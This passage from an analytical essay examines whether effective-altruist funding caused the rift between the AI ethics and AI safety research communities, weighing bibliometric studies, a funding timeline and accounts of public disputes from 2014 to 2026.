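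Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own marks, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on their marks.

The model had classified only 100 of the 272 papers as disengaged. If 1% of all the papers it classified as disengaged were really confrontational, there would be about 34 such papers, more than the 32 that the study found, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

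Neither study shows when the split began. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, and the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study begin in 2018, but Crawford's attack came in 2016 and the two fields already met separately by then. Roytburg and Miller count papers by year, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but they measured collaboration for all the years together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give one total for each group. The results therefore do not show whether the fields moved apart after the FTX collapse or at any other time. Most of the quarrel also took place in newspapers, open letters and Twitter posts, which neither study includes.

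### Relations in late 2026

The fields now have a shared professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They praised the association for bringing the fields together, but noted that even its call for papers put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They proposed joint sessions with reviewers from both fields, and shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

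They were less satisfied with the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and a large group of experts published in January 2025, and they said it largely neglected bias. That seems too harsh, because the report has a section on bias as well as one on loss of control. People from both fields wrote or advised on it, including Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, who had won one of FLI's first grants, and Deborah Raji, who had audited face-analysis software with Buolamwini. Raji was also the lead author of the paper on AI's missing abilities, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as radical confrontation. She worked with safety researchers on the report even though her paper disputed their field's assumptions.

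Conference papers that engage with the other field are more likely to discuss values. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, about a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with how an AI system should reason about morality or learn what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the papers that engage with the other field deals with making systems robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Yet technical safeguards can create problems for both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups.

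It is unclear whether ethics researchers supported the 2026 calls to slow AI development. Both studies stop in 2025, and the DAIR reply of 2023 gave reasons for either answer. It called for regulation to control the companies, and described the race to build larger systems as a choice they made for profit. But it also rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run". It argued that the people whom AI already harms, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, should have a say in what companies build, and a slower race would not give them one.

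## Do the dates fit the claim?

Effective-altruist money could have created the disagreement between the two groups, split people who already disagreed into two fields, or made those fields hostile to each other. The order of events would be different in each case. Musk's gift appears in the money column because critics often count it as effective-altruist funding, although he did not give it on the movement's behalf.

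| Year | AI ethics | EA-aligned money for AI safety | Public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First FAT/ML workshop, December | Two institutes spend $1.75 million, from several donors | Roboticists dismiss fears of superintelligence |
| 2015 | FAT/ML continues | Musk gives $10 million, January; Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million, August | Matthews, a journalist, criticises effective altruists' interest in AI |
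| 2016 | ProPublica's article on COMPAS; first AI Now symposium | $5.6 million for Russell's centre, August | Crawford's newspaper article, June |
| 2017 | $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund; AI Now opens | $30 million for OpenAI, March | Whittaker complains of attention to the distant future |
| 2018 | First FAT* conference | £13.3 million for FHI | Baum describes two factions |
| 2019 | ACM takes on FAT* | Tallinn's fund begins making grants | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh describe two camps |
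| 2020 | Gebru loses her post at Google, December | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund continue | Essay in Current Affairs attacks Bostrom, Tegmark and Musk |
| 2021 | "Stochastic Parrots"; FAccT suspends Google as a sponsor | Total for the year passes $100 million | Torres attacks longtermism |
| 2022 | AI Now becomes independent of its university | FTX Future Fund opens in February and closes in November | Aaronson's lecture and Gebru's Wired article, November |
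| 2023 | Interest in AI ethics rises on most measures | About $80 million from three funders | DAIR's reply to the pause letter, March |
| 2024 | FAccT receives 725 submissions | About $81 million from the same three | Gebru and Torres link the pursuit of AGI to eugenics |
| 2025–26 | Ten foundations promise $500 million; FAccT accepts 325 papers in 2026 | Coefficient Giving gives about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026 | Criticism continues in academic papers |

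### The order of events

Fairness researchers held their first workshop a month before Musk's gift and eight months before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, so neither donor can have caused them to organise separately. Fear of machines that escape human control is older than both fields. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring closer a catastrophe in which they dominated people. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues date the start of today's AI safety community to the early 2000s, about ten years before effective altruism became an organised movement. Roboticists publicly rejected the fear in 2014, when the whole AI safety field was spending less than $2 million a year. So money did not create the disagreement about whether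 superintelligence is a danger.

The dates are less clear for ethics researchers in particular. Crawford's article of June 2016 came 17 months after Musk's gift and ten months after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, and she mentioned the millions of dollars that the warnings had attracted, so the order of events fits the claim. But she was mainly complaining about attention, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hawking's warning had drawn plenty of it in 2014, before the gift, so she could have written most of the article without Musk's money.

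The answer also depends on which donors count. Effective altruists had supplied only a small part of the money Crawford could have known about, so the dates fit a claim about technology billionaires better than one about effective altruism. Gebru's 2022 list of seven donors included Musk and Thiel, which suggests she had the broader claim in mind.

Even some critics of the movement say the ideas came before the money. Émile Torres told the podcast host Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains what most companies do but only part of what the leading AI companies do. In Torres's account, two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already belonged to circles that expected superintelligence to be the most important event in human history, and started the company for that reason. Google bought it in 2014, hoping to make money.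 If Torres is right, the large investors came because people who already held these beliefs had built something worth buying.

A smaller donor, Peter Thiel, was involved earlier, however. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who was then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor. They trace the community's culture first to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond human limits, and then to the "rationalists" who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruism became a growing influence only in the 2010s, after Thiel had begun giving.

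The claim that grants turned one community into two has a different problem, because the ethics side left the shared conferences first. In May 2021 AI safety still had no independent conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), and its researchers met in workshops and panels at the large machine-learning conferences. Fairness researchers had moved out of those conferences in 2018, with help from a grant funded largely by Hoffman and Omidyar. If separate conferences are a sign of separate fields, foundation money for ethics had more to do with the separation than Open Philanthropy did. But AI safety separated mainly through institutes, fellowships and web forums, where Open Philanthropy's money mattered a great deal.

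### Did hostility grow with the grants?

If money made the two fields hostile, the attacks should have become more frequent or harsher as the grants grew. The biggest early increase came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research rose, by one tally, from $6.6 million the year before to $43.2 million, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Ethics researchers apparently took no notice. Whittaker's complaint in October 2017 was about attention, and in the following months people from both fields joined the Partnership on AI and spoke at the same conference in New Orleans.

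The OpenAI grant did cause a lasting argument, but among people concerned with safety. Campos and Schiff report that some of them think it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous systems closer. Defenders, citing Moskovitz, answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the grant, which neither can observe. The critics' view resembles Gebru's complaint about the race for larger models, though her concern was hateful text rather than extinction.

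The figures for 2021 and 2022 fit the claim much better. Karen Hao reports in the "Gods and Demons" chapter of *Empire of AI* that funding for AI safety research backed by effective altruists passed $100 million in each of those years, after averaging less than half as much per year over the previous seven. Torres's essays against longtermism and Aaronson's lecture date from the same two years. But the harsh essay in Current Affairs came out in July 2020, and Yudkowsky mocked AI ethics that December, so the hostility had begun before the increase.

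Funding amounts also fit the claim badly after 2022. The attack that named the most donors, Gebru's article, appeared three weeks after one of the biggest had gone bankrupt. Total grants rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2025, partly because of a difference in counting, but no known exchange since has matched those of the winter of 2022–23. Writers still make harsh accusations. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, ties the safety community to eugenics and finds it "no surprise" that such a field does not consider discrimination catastrophic enough to address. It mentions "overlapping funding networks" once, in a summary of Ahmed's work. Funding was many times larger than in 2021, but the paper's complaint was still about ideas.

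Publicity explains the timing better than the amount of money does. The OpenAI grant was on Open Philanthropy's website in 2017, but few people outside the movement look at a foundation's grant pages. Bankman-Fried was famous. Hao describes his sports-marketing deals, which involved the American football player Tom Brady and Formula One, and his tens of millions of dollars in donations to politicians of both parties. At the start of 2022 he promised to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. His fund gave AI safety only about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has given it, yet his fraud conviction probably did more to persuade people that the movement's money was suspect. The claim that money led to hostility therefore holds up best if it refers to Bankman-Fried's notoriety.

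Critics may also have cared more about the funding gap between the two fields than about the amount either received. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that belief in artificial general intelligence attracts "far more funding" than work on the everyday harms of AI. But in January 2017 the largest fund for AI ethics was still larger than Open Philanthropy's known AI grants, and Crawford's attack came before then. So ethics researchers cannot have started the quarrel because effective altruists were outspending them, though being outspent may well have made it worse by 2022.

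### Did the critics want the same grants?

The best-known critics do not seem to have applied for effective-altruist grants, so competition for that money seems an unlikely motive for their attacks. Crawford and Gebru had jobs at technology companies, AI Now had other funders, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it was less likely to pay for work on inequality, so ethics researchers had little reason to apply. Unsuccessful applications are usually private, however, and discovering one could change this conclusion.

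Torres is the clearest exception, having spent ten years in the movement, often working on AI safety, before turning against it over its philosophy, though people who leave a movement can have personal reasons as well. The fiercest competition for this money was among people who agreed that the danger was real, such as the 300 or so teams that applied to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Some researchers inside the field have written that they feared losing funding if they criticised it. If many felt the same, sympathetic critics may have kept quiet and left the criticism to outsiders, which would make the two groups look more opposed than they were.

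Ethics and safety researchers may now compete directly for some funding, but this competition came after the quarrel had started. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a $20 million pool of safety grants at the National Science Foundation and credited effective-altruist philanthropies with getting it started. The foundation also funds a great deal of other computing research, so ethics researchers could reasonably see the safety grants as money they might have had.

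Critics had also had trouble getting published in journals, and effective altruists were not the obstacle there. Jenna Burrell, who had co-written the report on the 2018 Berkeley meeting with Mulligan and Kluttz, told Hendrix that she knew of many unpublished papers about power in the AI industry whose authors could not find a publisher. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said reviewers had found the papers too negative or too general about the people they described, even at meetings that mixed computer science with other disciplines. Burrell and Metcalf collected the papers in a 2024 issue of the journal *First Monday*, which included Gebru and Torres's article on eugenics and Ahmed's study of AI safety.

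### How grants could widen the gap

Ahmed's study comes closest to describing how the funding works. She and four colleagues at Princeton began it in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was rich and his fund had just opened. They used the fund's grants as a starting point to find out who worked on AI safety, and they also studied the careers site 80,000 Hours. They then examined how the community spreads its ideas, from web forums to prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed people in the community to learn how outsiders came to join a small, close-knit group.

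She found that some of them wanted funding. She told Hendrix that several computer science professors had used money from the FTX Future Fund to buy themselves out of a term's teaching, and had treated it as an ordinary grant without asking what the donor believed. This is good evidence that the money drew people into safety research, since the professors would otherwise have spent that time teaching, but it isn't evidence that the money changed their opinions.

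Careers advice had a subtler effect. According to Ahmed, 80,000 Hours ranked problems by much the same rule as Karnofsky, and in its early days presented AI safety as neglected because so many people were already working on ethics. That rule could keep new recruits out of AI ethics even if their advisers admired the field, because other people were already funding it. This effect depends on AI safety being short of money, and Ahmed points out that it no longer is.

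Prize competitions attracted people in a similar way. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries and gave a separate $75,000 prize to a group of forecasting researchers to encourage challenges to its own worldview. Paying people to disagree is not buying conclusions, but entrants could disagree only on those two questions, so an essay arguing that biased policing mattered more would have been off the subject. The critics make a similar point about tobacco companies, which also influenced science by choosing the questions.

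Open Philanthropy's grants also paid for much of what a new researcher needs. Campos and Schiff list training, fellowships, internships, conferences and independent research, as well as new organisations. One programme, SERI MATS, places candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Campos and Schiff explain that universities had no degrees or other credentials for the field the funders were building, so the funders had to judge people without the usual evidence. With this support, a student could learn about AI safety, find a mentor, publish on a forum and get a job without meeting anybody who studied discrimination.

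Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that these activities reinforce each other and hold together what they call an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their work to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, risks becoming a monoculture, and has great influence on policy for its size. The paper's proposed remedy is to require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. That would make the research more open, but people in the other field would still need a reason to read it.

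The study is limited as evidence about the split. Ahmed and her colleagues say that they did not examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they cannot show that the two groups would have been closer without the grants. They chose where to look partly by following a funder's grants, which made them likely to find that money was important. They did not make a comparison with researchers who did similar work unpaid. Contributors to the special issue reviewed each other's papers, and Ahmed had once worked at AI Now. These facts don't make her observations wrong. She describes most of the people she interviewed as sincere, and notes that they did a lot of unpaid work and that some wore the movement's merchandise while saying they did not accept all its ideas.

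Ahmed makes a stronger claim in interviews than her study supports. On Overthink she said that the idea of AI safety would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. But earlier in the same conversation she called the release of ChatGPT "the main thing that happened". Both may be true, since grants had paid for institutes and researchers who were ready to talk when ChatGPT made journalists and politicians interested. FTX's bankruptcy is a rough test. In 2022 Ahmed asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the whole community was gone a year later. The community grew despite losing one of its two largest donors. It still had Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, so its growth shows only that it did not depend on Bankman-Fried.

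She also told Overthink that the people most certain of disaster, who want to stop building advanced AI, are "not particularly well funded". That is harder to reconcile with the claim that donors manufactured the alarm. Yet Gebru criticises these people too, arguing that calling a system powerful enough to be dangerous advertises it. Critics who also attack the poorer safety groups must object to something other than money.

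Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues also worked on a second study, which the university's technology policy centre, CITP, describes as an investigation of how alignment researchers work. That study may show more directly whether a grant changes what someone studies.

### Other causes, and when they began

Old differences in ideas can explain the separation without donor funding. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a bad outcome on a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions that built and used the system. Safety researchers therefore try to control the machine, and ethics researchers ask whose interests it serves. Roytburg and Miller add that some engineers find calls for justice too vague to turn into changes to a model's design. They call this the "scoping argument" and suggest that it and the distraction argument both keep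 the fields apart. However, they measured who writes papers together and did not test either explanation.

These differences already existed in 2014, so they explain the separation well. But because they stayed constant, something else must have changed to turn relations from tolerable in 2018 to hostile in 2022.

One change was the arrival of large language models. Until about 2020 the two fields mostly studied different things, with ethics researchers examining systems such as credit scoring and safety researchers considering hypothetical robots. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, both were studying the same few products from the same few companies and disagreed about what was wrong with them. "Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, warned that readers would imagine a mind behind the text. Many safety researchers thought that GPT-3 brought dangerous machines closer. Each side's main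 message now undermined the other's.

The timing of progress in language models fits the hostility better than the timing of the grants does, but the two causes are not independent. Hao writes that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made the danger seem more urgent, and that this sense of urgency both attracted money and was encouraged by it. If she is right, some of the funding in 2021 and 2022 resulted from the same progress that was making the two fields argue. Comparing only the grant amounts and the quarrels would therefore overstate the grants' role.

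Companies also changed how they treated their own ethics researchers, beginning with a dispute over language models. Google's removal of Gebru and Mitchell in the winter of 2020–21 can explain why ethics researchers came to distrust funders, but not why effective altruists became a target, since the movement had no part in Google's decision.

The connection is probably that some effective altruists had moved into the companies. Campos and Schiff describe how, around 2015, leadership of the safety field passed from Yudkowsky's institute to a group that included Karnofsky, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were less pessimistic and more willing to work with industry. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team, and after 2020 Amodei left to found Anthropic. Someone who had just lost a job at a large AI company would not have seen people who funded safety research and also invested in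 a new AI company as an independent check on the industry. Open Philanthropy's grants had strengthened this group, so here the money contributed to the hostility indirectly, by bringing AI safety closer to companies that ethics researchers already distrusted.

Competition for politicians' attention came last. Before 2023, AI ethics had done unusually well in politics. Campos and Schiff note that government plans for AI almost always had long sections on ethics. They also note that the safety field turned from mainly technical research towards policy after ChatGPT. By one tally, grants for governing advanced AI rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $18.4 million in 2023. Ethics researchers used to advising governments now competed with a funded safety field. But Aaronson's lecture and Gebru's article date from November 2022, months before the pause letter, so this rivalry can only have intensified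 an existing quarrel.

The distraction argument is also most convincing when applied to attention, because nobody can create more of it. Metcalf complained to Hendrix that the movement's non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much room that left for other views. Ahmed's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. She thinks its provisions on very powerful models, which used a law written for military production, took energy away from ordinary regulation. But the order also had a section on civil rights and discrimination, so officials had not simply replaced one subject with the other.

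Ahmed also says that philanthropic money places journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on recent *Time* lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. Neither fact shows what the journalists would have written without the funding. Some advocates for present concerns who talked to her thought safety researchers had captured the public's idea of the future because their own side was too busy with current harms to describe a future anyone would want. Burrell told Hendrix that her side did not need a competing grand vision, and that AI should solve particular problems in particular fields, such as diagnosing a disease.
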